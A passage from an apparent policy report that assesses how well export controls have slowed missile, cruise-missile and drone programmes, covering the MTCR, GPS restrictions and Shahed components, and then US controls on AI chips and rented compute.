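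This long delay was the control's clearest effect, but it probably did little to limit India's missiles. The Wire points out that cryogenic rockets make poor weapons because they take days to fuel. American officials had some reason to worry about the wider know-how, because India had moved rocket technology from civilian to military programmes before. But India tested its Agni missile in 1989, before the engine deal, and by 2018 it had tested one with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

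### Did denial spur India on?

Many Indians think losing the deal helped their space programme by making it self-reliant. Sidhu's Arms Control Today article makes a similar claim about missiles. *The impact of export controls on indigenous technology development* (Baskaran, 2000) found that export controls had caused India's space programme "only small delays" and had forced it to plan its own technology more carefully.

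The history of the cryogenic engine supports part of this claim. ISRO had argued for years over whether to build or buy one, and it committed to building only after Russia withdrew. Two Indian companies made even the early prototypes, and ISRO arranged for Indian suppliers to make the materials. It then designed a second, simpler cryogenic engine without relying on the Russian design. The Viking engine provides similar evidence, since ISRO's ability to import it seems to have crowded out work on an engine of its own.

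Going by the dates, denial did not get India the technology sooner, although the claim is often taken to mean that it did. The original deal included the technology to make the engines in India, so a successful purchase would also have led to Indian production, probably years earlier. Baskaran was writing in 2000, ten years before the Indian engine first flew, and could not have known how long the delay would be. Denial seems to have slowed India down but made it more independent in the long run. A supplier that only wants to delay the buyer may accept that result, but it gives up later influence over the buyer.

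Baskaran argues that controls hurt most when a state is still learning the basics. He thinks the MTCR came too late to do serious harm to India, which had already passed that stage in most areas. Cryogenic engines were an exception, and the delay there was longest.

### South Korea's negotiated limits

The United States held back the missile programme of its ally South Korea. In 1979 South Korea accepted a range limit of 180 kilometres in return for American missile technology. The two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometres in 2001, when South Korea joined the MTCR, and to 800 kilometres in 2012. They dropped the limit on warhead weight in 2017 and ended the remaining restrictions in May 2021.

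The limits lasted 42 years, longer than any delay in the other cases, although South Korean industry could have built longer-range missiles well before they ended. South Korea complied because it relied on the United States for its defence and much of its military technology. It still had a strong motive to build longer-range missiles as North Korea's improved, which is largely why the United States agreed to relax the limits. The limits ended without anyone evading them, because the supplier's view of the danger had changed.

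### The Scud and the second tier of suppliers

Most of the states that were not stopped started with the Scud or bought from countries outside the regime. About a dozen countries already had Scuds in 1987, and Karp writes that the MTCR's negotiators had given up on stopping the missile's spread before they announced the regime. The 300-kilometre threshold covered the Scud, but the Soviet Union, which sold most of them, was not a member, and export rules could not recover missiles already delivered.

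Scud technology was also easy to copy. The CIA called it "very basic" and thought Iraqi engineers had grasped it quickly. Iraq sent blueprints for Scud parts to many companies in Western and Eastern Europe, so that no single company would see enough to recognise a missile. Engineers could then make the design fly farther by cutting the payload, lengthening the fuel tanks or, in one Iraqi space rocket, clustering five Scud bodies together. The resulting missiles were inaccurate but could still terrify the people of a city.

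North Korea became the main seller of this kind of missile. It probably got its first Scuds from Egypt around 1980, learned to make them, and sold them to Iran and Syria. It then developed the Nodong, with a range of about 1,000 kilometres, and sold it to Iran and Pakistan. China designed two solid-fuel missiles, the M-9 and M-11, for export in the 1980s. Its sale to Saudi Arabia of a much larger missile, with a range of 2,700 kilometres, became known in 1988. These countries formed a second tier of suppliers, behind the industrial states that founded the regime.

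The regime probably did more to send customers to this second tier of suppliers than to create it. China had been building missiles for decades, and North Korea had its Scuds several years before the MTCR existed. But Sidhu is partly right that the regime produced the second tier by pushing its targets to build their own industries. A state that has paid for a missile factory has good reason to sell some of the output, and the CIA expected Iraq to start selling missile technology if its budget became too tight.

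Second-tier suppliers sold complete missiles and Scud technology, but they could not replace everything. Iraq still looked to Western Europe for solid-fuel motors and good guidance systems. The CIA expected Iraq to turn to China or India if it lost those suppliers, but switching would have taken time and might have given Iraq worse parts.

### Pakistan, North Korea and Iran

Pakistan wanted missiles that could carry nuclear weapons to India. It could not buy them from MTCR members, so it got M-11s from China in the early 1990s, as Karp and Sidhu report. China advertised the M-11's range as 280 kilometres, just under the MTCR limit. American officials replied that with a lighter warhead it met the Category I threshold. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese firms for transferring M-11 technology, then lifted them in 1992 to get China to promise to follow the MTCR guidelines.

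That promise did not prevent Pakistan from building a missile force. Spector reports that by 2018 it had missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead at least 1,200 kilometres. There is little sign that the MTCR delayed Pakistan much, since it had a willing supplier and India's missiles gave it an urgent reason to buy. Sanctions on China might have worked better if Washington had not also wanted China's cooperation on other matters.

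North Korea had even less to lose, since it was already isolated and under a broad American embargo. Missile sales were also an important source of income, so the usual threats meant little. How much it relied on imports is less clear. For years most analysts thought it had developed its missiles from the Scud largely by itself. Then in 2010 it displayed the Musudan, which appears to derive from a Soviet submarine-launched missile, and Karp cites later research suggesting that North Korea relied on Russian missiles and technology for its Scuds and Nodongs too. If so, tighter control of Russian exports might have slowed the programme considerably. North Korea's own exports have fallen since the early 1990s, but the analyst Joshua Pollack attributes this more to a shortage of buyers than to export controls.

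Iran wanted missiles because of its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iraqi missiles hit its cities and it could not reliably buy combat aircraft, so it used missiles as a substitute for an air force. It bought Scuds and Nodongs from North Korea and built an industry around them, but still imported some parts that were hard to make. American officials alleged in diplomatic cables that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a missile by deflecting its exhaust, were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010.

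The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) calls Iran the most active missile proliferator in the Middle East, with missiles that can reach 2,000 kilometres. Iran launched a military satellite in 2020 and now flies both liquid- and solid-fuel launchers. In June 2025 it fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, and that September the UN restored its earlier sanctions, including those on Iran's missile programme. Iran has also given missile technology to armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen, Iraq, Gaza and Syria, and taught some of them to combine simple local parts with more complex ones from Iran. A licensing system designed for exports between governments does very little to restrict these transfers.

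### What separated the outcomes

Condor II is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were working on the same missile and faced the same embargo, but Argentina and Egypt quit while Iraq continued alone. Iraq had oil money and hostile neighbours, and it wanted missiles more than American approval. Egypt had its peace with Israel and its American aid to protect. Argentina had a new civilian government and needed credit.

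The other cases fit the same pattern fairly well. The judgements in this table are rough, especially those about motive.

| Programme | Supplier outside the regime | Motive by the early 1990s | American leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | None of similar quality | Fading | Credit, technology | Ended |
| Iraq | Scuds, smuggling networks | Strong | Little | Continued until the 1991 war |
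| Brazil | None evident | Fading | Launcher technology | Missiles ended |
| South Africa | Israel, until 1991–92 | Fading | Sanctions, pressure on Israel | Ended |
| Taiwan | None evident | Strong | Arms, protection | Launcher ended |
| India (cryogenic engine) | Russia, for finished engines only | Strong | Pressure on Russia | Delayed by perhaps 6–12 years |
| South Korea | None needed | Strong | Alliance, technology | Capped until 2021 |
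| Pakistan | China, North Korea | Strong | Weak | Continued |
| North Korea | Russian sources, probably | Strong | Very little | Continued |
| Iran | North Korea, China | Strong | Very little | Continued |

The controls sometimes succeeded even when a state had a strong motive to acquire missiles. Taiwan and South Korea both had dangerous neighbours, but they accepted limits because they valued American protection more than the missiles they gave up. Every state in the table that stopped or accepted a cap had something to gain from the United States or something to lose. The states that continued had both a strong motive and another source of missiles or parts. Ten cases are too few to show which of those two mattered more, and a state's motive can be wrongly judged weak just because the state gave up.

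Pressure on suppliers often worked better than pressure on buyers. The United States had little influence over South Africa's government or India's space agency, but it could offer Russia a place in the space station and threaten Israel's defence trade. This approach works only when the supplier has valuable ties to the United States, and North Korea, another supplier, never had any.

Dependence on foreign parts mattered most early in a programme. The CIA expected Iraq to be able to run its missile factories without foreign help within about five years of starting production, after which suppliers' refusals to sell would have hurt it much less. The agency thought the best way to slow Iraq until then was to deny it technology in areas where it was still weak. Its main example was guidance and control, which Argentina had never mastered either.

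## Cruise missiles and drones after guidance became cheap

Guidance became cheap in the 1990s, at least for cruise missiles, which fly on wings and under power all the way to the target. Suppliers had tightly controlled the older guidance methods. This case comes closest in the missile record to testing how much a control achieves once the price of the controlled technology collapses.

### How a cruise missile finds its way

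The oldest method is inertial navigation. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds them up to work out where the missile is. The method needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But small measurement errors accumulate during the flight, which *Cruise missile proliferation* (Hoffmann, 2021) calls integration drift.

Drift is worst for slow weapons because they take longer to reach the target. If the error grows by one kilometre an hour, a jet-powered missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour would miss a target 800 kilometres away by one kilometre, and a propeller drone flying at 200 would miss it by four. Either miss might not matter much with a nuclear warhead, but it would make a conventional warhead nearly useless.

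During the Cold War, engineers used terrain matching to correct a cruise missile's drift. The missile measures the height of the ground beneath it, compares it with a stored map and adjusts its course. A related system compares pictures from an onboard camera with stored images. In *The Neglected Dimension* (2002), Dennis Gormley of the International Institute for Strategic Studies listed three things that had kept other countries from copying these systems: the maps came from highly classified reconnaissance satellites, a mapping organisation was prohibitively expensive, and strong export controls covered the matching systems.

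Satellite navigation made all of this much less necessary. A receiver that picks up four satellites can calculate its position in three dimensions. The inertial system then only has to cover the time until the next fix, so its quality hardly matters as long as the signal continues. In one second, a system that drifts by a kilometre an hour adds less than 30 centimetres of error, and one ten times worse adds less than three metres.

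Ballistic missiles gained less from satellite guidance than cruise missiles did. Gormley and McMahon, writing in the mid-1990s, pointed out that developing countries' ballistic missiles could use satellite corrections only until the engine cut out, early in the flight, whereas a cruise missile could correct its course all the way to the target. They expected at least half of the ballistic missiles to still miss by more than 200 to 300 metres.

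### Attempts to restrict satellite navigation

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces but let anyone use a less accurate version of the signal. That version was still accurate to about 30 metres, which worried the Pentagon, so it degraded the civilian signal to 100 metres horizontally and 140 metres vertically. Military users had an encrypted signal accurate to about 15 metres.

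Civilian engineers had a way to correct the degraded signal. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the one the satellites give it, and broadcast the difference. Other receivers within a few hundred kilometres have nearly the same error, so they can subtract it. Gormley and McMahon reported that this correction could make the civilian signal ten times more accurate and that the equipment was on sale around the world. They thought the Pentagon might have to stop degrading the signal.

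The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal on 1 May 2000. By 2002 the standard signal was accurate to better than 10 metres, according to Bolkcom (2002), a Congressional Research Service analyst who testified to the Senate on cruise missiles. The degradation had probably never much hindered attacks on large targets, since a weapon that lands 100 metres from its aim point can still hit an airfield or a refinery.

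Limits on exported receivers worked better against ballistic missiles than against cruise missiles. The MTCR's Annex covers airborne receivers that work at speeds above 600 metres per second, as well as military ones that resist jamming or decrypt restricted signals. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres is travelling at about 1,700 metres per second when its motor burns out, so an ordinary receiver would fail before then. Most cruise missiles fly at less than 300 metres per second, so an ordinary receiver works for them.

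The United States could still have shut foreign users out of GPS in a war, but other countries were building alternatives. Russia expected to complete its own system, GLONASS, in 1995 or 1996. Gormley and McMahon thought receivers that used both systems would appeal to buyers who feared that Washington would degrade GPS. China was planning a system called Twin Star, and Hoffmann lists its present system, BeiDou, among those that guide cruise missiles. The European Union and India have also built their own. Relying on a rival's military signal gives a country a good reason to want its own system, though American restrictions did not cause all of this, since GLONASS dates from the Cold War. With several systems in orbit, no single government can switch satellite navigation off.

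### What guidance costs

In 2002 an accurate stand-alone inertial system for a commercial aircraft cost roughly $150,000, by Gormley's figures. A less accurate one cost a third of that, and adding a GPS receiver made it far more accurate than the expensive one. Gormley estimated that the combination let a buyer advance 15 years in guidance technology. Inertial units also became lighter. Bolkcom testified that a typical one weighed 25 pounds in 1988 and about one pound in 2002.

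For more recent years, the price of a complete drone sets an upper limit on the price of its guidance. The best-known example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia has used against Ukraine since 2022. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, which covers attacks up to the end of 2024, assumes each one costs $35,000. That price also covers the airframe, engine and warhead, so the guidance must cost less than a quarter of what the accurate inertial system cost in 2002, even before adjusting for inflation.

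Estimates of the Shahed's cost vary widely, partly because some are prices and others are production costs. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, leaked documents show that Russia at first paid Iran more than $370,000 per drone, with large discounts for bulk orders. UNN's *Russia wants to produce over 6,000 "Shaheds" per month* reports that a Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN the average price was $200,000 in 2022 and the cost had fallen to about $70,000 by 2025. That is a fall of about 30 per cent a year, but some of it came from eliminating Iran's profit margin, since by 2025 Russia was making the drones itself at Alabuga in Tatarstan.

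| What the money bought | Date | Price or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate inertial system, without GPS | 2002 | $150,000 | Gormley |
| Less accurate inertial system, before adding GPS | 2002 | $50,000 | Gormley |
| Complete Shahed from Iran, depending on order size | 2022 | $193,000 to over $370,000 | UNITED24 Media |
| Complete Shahed made in Russia | 2025 | About $70,000 | UNN |
| Complete Shahed made in Russia | 2024 | $35,000 (assumed) | CSIS |

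The delay formula assumes that a capability gets cheaper at a steady rate, but accurate guidance got cheaper suddenly, when satellite navigation replaced terrain matching, the controlled method. Tracking the cost of terrain matching through the 1980s would have given no warning of this. A missile builder with a satellite receiver no longer needed the classified maps used for terrain matching, so accurate guidance could get cheaper even if the controls on terrain matching held.

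### How far cruise missiles spread

Alberque and Wright counted three states with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one non-state group in 2021. These figures make sense only for land-attack missiles, since more than 70 countries already had anti-ship cruise missiles by the mid-1990s. Hoffmann also found at least 23 states with land-attack missiles, 12 of which had made their own. Both counts predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An updated total would depend heavily on whether it included slow, propeller-driven drones, which Hoffmann treats as a separate kind of weapon.

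Cruise missiles began to spread later than experts expected. Gormley and McMahon predicted a considerable threat by the end of the 1990s, but in 2002 Gormley explained why land-attack cruise missiles had still not spread widely. Perhaps the main reason, he thought, was that states had less need for an alternative to ballistic missiles while there were no effective defences against them. Ballistic missiles also brought more prestige, and armed forces built around aircraft, tanks and ships had trouble fitting cruise missiles in. The cheap components were also still new, and Gormley and McMahon had warned that developing countries would find it hard to combine them into a working weapon.

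Land-attack missiles began to spread across the Middle East and Asia only after 2004, about a decade after GPS was fully deployed. In a 2009 article, Gormley described new missiles or development programmes in Iran, India, Pakistan, China, Taiwan and South Korea, and stressed that most of the new programmes owed much to foreign engineers. China helped Pakistan, and Russia helped both China and India. In 2001, Iran bought at least six Soviet-designed Kh-55 missiles through arms dealers in Ukraine. Hoffmann adds that China and Pakistan learned from American Tomahawks recovered intact in Pakistan.

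Cheap guidance accounts for only part of the increase, because MTCR members never agreed to restrict cruise missiles as firmly as ballistic missiles. In 1998 France and Britain decided to sell a stealthy cruise missile, the Black Shaheen, to the United Arab Emirates despite American objections. The United States itself let South Korea develop cruise missiles with a longer range than it allowed for the country's ballistic missiles.

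The Annex's wording also became narrower. In 1987 it covered flight-control systems "usable in" long-range missiles, but by 2002 it covered only those designed or modified for them. Small companies therefore did not need even a case-by-case review to sell equipment for turning a manned aircraft into a drone. Gormley wanted to restore the old wording, which would have closed the gap but also required officials to review a growing civilian trade.

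### What investigators found in the Shahed

Gormley warned in 2002 that a "poor man's cruise missile" could be built from a kit aeroplane, a piston engine and a commercial autopilot for perhaps $50,000. Existing drones might also be converted into cruise missiles. *Addressing the Cruise Missile Threat* (Gormley, 2002) cited a study of more than 600 drone models, nearly 80 per cent of which could fly over 300 kilometres one way.

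The Shahed-136 nearly matched that description. It is 3.5 metres long, has a 50-horsepower piston engine and carries about 50 kilograms of explosive up to a reported 2,000 kilometres. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the original navigation unit combined satellite navigation with an inertial system that kept the drone roughly on course when it lost the signal. The payload is far below the 500-kilogram threshold for the MTCR's Category I.

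The best evidence about the parts in Shahed-type drones comes from wreckage. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons recovered from war zones, supplied the data for Hayes (2025), *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, an IISS report published that September. The organisation's investigators examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones recovered between 2022 and 2024. They identified the brand of more than 1,400, and all but 15 of those came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. In a broader sample of 3,211 components, 36 per cent of those from Russia's missiles were Russian, compared with only 7 per cent of those from its drones.

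Most of the foreign parts were ordinary commercial electronics, and some were counterfeits. The investigators found no evidence that the manufacturers had knowingly supplied the weapons programmes. They sent manufacturers over 1,500 requests to trace individual parts, and many of the supply chains led to the same few large distributors. Since 2022, many of these chains have started in or passed through China or Hong Kong. In one case, a European company legally sold parts to a Hong Kong distributor, whose listed customers were three Chinese wholesalers. The parts ended up in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine.

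Guidance equipment followed a similar route. KB Navis, the Russian maker of a satellite-navigation unit used in several cruise missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from China. New parts could arrive quickly. A Shahed drone recovered in April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made in January.

Hayes reports no direct evidence for the American claim that Russia was stripping dishwashers for chips, which Sullivan had cited as evidence that sanctions were working. A better sign that sanctions had some effect comes from a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukraine recovered in August 2024. Of its components made in 2021, 29 per cent were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those made in 2023. Russia seems to have replaced foreign parts in this missile while still relying on them for its mass-produced drones. This is only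 one missile, though, and nobody knows how well the replacements work.

The debris provides little evidence of whether the MTCR failed, because very few of the Shahed's components met its thresholds. Hayes thinks the regime still works fairly well for the small set of items it covers. In 2022, Western governments and Japan drew up a separate list of goods that Russia was likely to seek, which covers more than 90 per cent of the components in the three weapon types that investigators checked. But this list only warns exporters and does not itself require licences, and factories outside the participating countries make many of the goods on it.

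Wreckage is also limited as evidence because it shows which parts got through, but not which orders suppliers refused or how much extra the buyers paid. A chip looks the same whether it was bought at list price or at ten times that.

### The German engine

The Shahed's engine took longer to spread than its electronics. It is a copy of the L550E, a small aircraft engine designed by the German company Limbach. *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that tracks weapons procurement, reconstructs how Iran and then Russia got the engine. Iran probably acquired up to 34 L550Es in 2005 and 2006, using falsified licensing documents and front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. By March 2011 the Iranian company Mado was advertising copies.

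A few dozen engines are enough for a small fleet of reusable reconnaissance drones, but each attack by a drone that destroys itself uses up an engine. Iran displayed a forerunner of the Shahed in December 2014, and the design disappeared from public view until 2019. The Wisconsin Project suspects that a shortage of engines or other parts may have caused the gap, though other causes are equally possible. If engines were the problem, Iran took about five years to copy the engine and several more to produce it in quantity.

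Limbach's founding family sold the company in December 2011 to a businessman in Germany who came from Xiamen, China. A sister company there began producing Limbach engines the following year, and a Chinese firm bought the German company outright in 2017. By September 2013, a Beijing drone company was also advertising the Mado copies. In October 2022, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Drones in Ukraine Contain Western Brand Components* named the Beijing company as the maker of the engine in downed Shaheds.

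There is no proof that Limbach sold engines or parts to Iran. The evidence that its Chinese branch, Xiamen Limbach, supplied Russia is much stronger. According to the Wisconsin Project, the Russian manufacturer Kupol bought L550E engines from Xiamen Limbach through intermediaries for its own version of the drone. The United States and the European Union sanctioned Xiamen Limbach in late 2024, when it presumably already had everything it needed to keep making the engines.

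Export licensing could stop a shipment of engines, but not the sale of the company that knew how to make them. The Wisconsin Project argues that governments should review foreign takeovers of companies that make such parts. Reviewers in 2017 would have had good reason for concern, since Iran had already bought Limbach engines illegally and Mado's copies were on sale in China. But a review might not have achieved much, because the Xiamen factory had already been open for five years.

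### What stayed hard to get

Some parts of an advanced cruise missile never became consumer goods. The most important was the small turbofan, a jet engine that burns less fuel at subsonic speeds by sending some of the incoming air around its core. Manufacturers generally prefer turbofans for missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. In 2002 Gormley described turbofans as tightly controlled, while around ten manufacturers sold simpler turbojets without restriction. Bolkcom thought most countries of concern could get turbofans, stealth technology and terrain-following navigation only by buying them.

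Two decades later, efficient engines were still among the chokepoints for Iranian drones, along with satellite data links and high-resolution sensors, according to a panel of specialists convened for the Wisconsin Project's *Clipping Tehran's Wings* (2023). The panel concluded that export controls and sanctions were part of the reason Iran's drones lagged behind American and Israeli ones. It was hardly neutral, since it included two former American missile-control officials, Speier and Van Diepen. But controls probably did help hold Iran back, since it had strong reasons to close the gap and had tried for decades. Iran says it has developed two small turbofans of its own.

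It is less clear how much the missing parts still matter. The Shahed gets its range by flying slowly on a light aircraft engine, so it doesn't need a turbofan. When Russia wanted faster drones, it used Chinese turbojets. Ukrainian military intelligence said in August 2026 that Russia was building about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month (Aris, 2026). Denying Russia turbofans would have been pointless anyway, because it already used them in its own long-range cruise missiles.

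Russia also found a partial substitute for satellite data links. In the summer of 2025 it began fitting its drones with Chinese radios that pass signals from one drone to the next, which let operators watch live video and change a drone's course in flight. This network works only when enough drones are in the air, so it is worse than a satellite link. Some drones also carried a Chinese thermal camera with a laser rangefinder. Russian drones therefore had versions of two of the missing capabilities less than three years after the panel published its list.

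Cheap guidance depends on weak satellite signals, which can be jammed. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the drones in some night attacks. Russia responded by fitting its drones with multi-element antennas, which can cancel interference from several directions at once. An antenna with four elements can counter three jammers, and one with eight can counter seven. Russian drones went from four elements in 2023 to sixteen in 2025, using antennas from both Russian factories and China. The MTCR restricts military receivers of this kind, but this did little to keep them off Russian drones, because Russia, a member, made its own and China, a non-member, supplied more.

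### Worse weapons in larger numbers

Defenders of the controls could argue that they still kept quality down, because a Shahed is a poor substitute for a modern cruise missile. This is largely true. The drone is slow and carries about a twentieth of the explosive of a Russian Kh-22 missile. According to CSIS data, around 10 per cent of Shaheds reached their targets between September 2022 and December 2024, compared with 95 per cent of Kh-22s.

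But Shaheds are so much cheaper that Russia can make up for their failures by launching more of them. At $35,000 per drone and a success rate of one in ten, Russia spends about $350,000 for each target it hits. CSIS estimates that Russia's most cost-effective missile, probably the Kh-22, costs around $1 million per target. At $70,000 per drone, Shaheds would cost $700,000 per target, which is still less than the missile, but at the $193,000 that Iran reportedly charged for large orders, they would cost $1.9 million. Shaheds therefore became more cost-effective than the missile only once Russia could get them for less than about $100,000 each.

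The success rate may also understate how well the real drones perform, because the data include decoys. The Kyiv Independent reports that decoys costing around $10,000 now make up roughly 40 per cent of Russian drone launches. If decoys made up the same share of the CSIS data and none hit anything, the cost per target would fall to about $250,000.

Cheap drones lose their cost advantage against targets that need a large warhead. A Shahed costs about $7,000 for every kilogram of explosive that reaches a target, compared with about $1,000 for a Kh-22. Several small explosions may wreck an electricity substation but will not necessarily destroy a bunker. Controls on larger and more capable missiles can still protect such targets, even when cheap drones are widely available.

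A crude weapon can still be hard to stop. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries intercepted all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened coalition forces but failed to detect any of the five primitive cruise missiles Iraq fired.

Export controls are also probably not the main reason the Shahed is so simple. The United States has access to the best engines and sensors in the world, yet it has built and used a low-cost drone modelled on the Shahed. China displayed a similar one in 2024.

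## Controls on AI chips and computing power

A speed limit on exported computers goes out of date within a few years because ordinary computers keep catching up with it, while one on satellite receivers can last for decades because cars and light aircraft are hardly faster than they were in 1987. The United States had this problem with computers in the 1990s, when it tried to keep supercomputers from foreign weapons designers, and has had it again with its controls on AI chips.

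### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

Western states restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, partly because fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the United States sorted countries into tiers and required a licence to export any computer above a tier's performance limit. One tier of about 50 countries included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. President Clinton set its limits in 1995, and he and his successor raised them five times.

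| Announced | Limit for military buyers (millions of theoretical operations per second) | Limit for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the civilian limit 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year, to keep up with the computers on the market. In 1999 an Apple television advertisement showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, because it was fast enough to be covered by the export limits. Buyers could also link several uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and in 2000 the GAO concluded that controlling individual machines no longer worked.

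A limit that rises as commercial computers get faster still keeps buyers from getting the newest machines. But by 2002 a military buyer in the restricted tier could get, without a licence, a computer 95 times faster than the 1995 limit allowed.

### Finished chips and chip factories

AI chip production depends on chokepoints such as TSMC and ASML, whereas in the 1990s many companies made processors good enough to use in a computing cluster. Chips are also easy to count, because inspectors can open shipments and analysts can use customs records to estimate how much computing power each country has bought. Nobody can make a similar estimate for stolen model weights or know-how, so computing power resembles missiles more closely than either of them does.

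A supplier can refuse to sell finished chips, the equipment for making them, or both. The MTCR makes a similar distinction: its members may export a complete missile on rare occasions but may not export a missile factory. The same reasoning applies to chips, because a data centre full of Nvidia chips becomes outdated within a few years, while a country with a modern chip factory can keep making chips and sell them to others.

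The controls on chipmaking equipment resemble the MTCR's factory ban but have larger gaps. ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. It has sold China many previous-generation machines, which Chinese chipmakers can use to print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, though this lowers output and raises costs. The controls also depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that senators have proposed compelling such allies to match American restrictions.

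The United States has a legal tool that the MTCR lacks. Its foreign direct product rules require licences for some goods that other countries make with American technology, including AI chips from Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended these rules to more chipmaking equipment. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Memory has since become the main bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers.

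### Which chips China may buy

The United States first restricted AI chips by performance on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which matched its A100 chip at arithmetic but exchanged data a third more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the data-exchange test. The new rule also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

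Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had fast memory but only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H100, its leading chip of 2022. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, a measure that leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s. That is about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $25,000 for an actual H100. The H20's memory made it better at running models than this comparison suggests, but Chinese buyers were clearly paying a lot for compute that the export controls allowed.

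American policy then changed direction several times. Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips up to about the H200's level, the rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, much as if the MTCR had moved an item from Category I to Category II. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

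*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. The H200 was a generation old, but according to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of that generation in December 2025.

Few H200s reached China, and Beijing was one of the main reasons. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent the following month, under its own import licences. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had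 to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. India's space agency kept buying Russian engines while it developed its own, but Beijing is holding back a foreign product that its companies want so that they will buy Chinese chips. American controls are therefore no longer the only cause of China's compute shortage.

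### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand if the customer was not under sanctions and the use was not forbidden.

The Biden administration had issued a much broader rule in January 2025, with a worldwide system of chip licences and new controls on some model weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

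In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that an older rule still required them to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

The Commerce Department announced the replacement rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers in those countries are exempt if they are headquartered in the United States. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it rents "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

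Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share their workloads through a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

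The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The rule will be difficult to enforce because the requirement does not apply to systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and several Chinese companies of both kinds also develop AI. Chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, so an inspector would have to check what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them.

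### Smuggling

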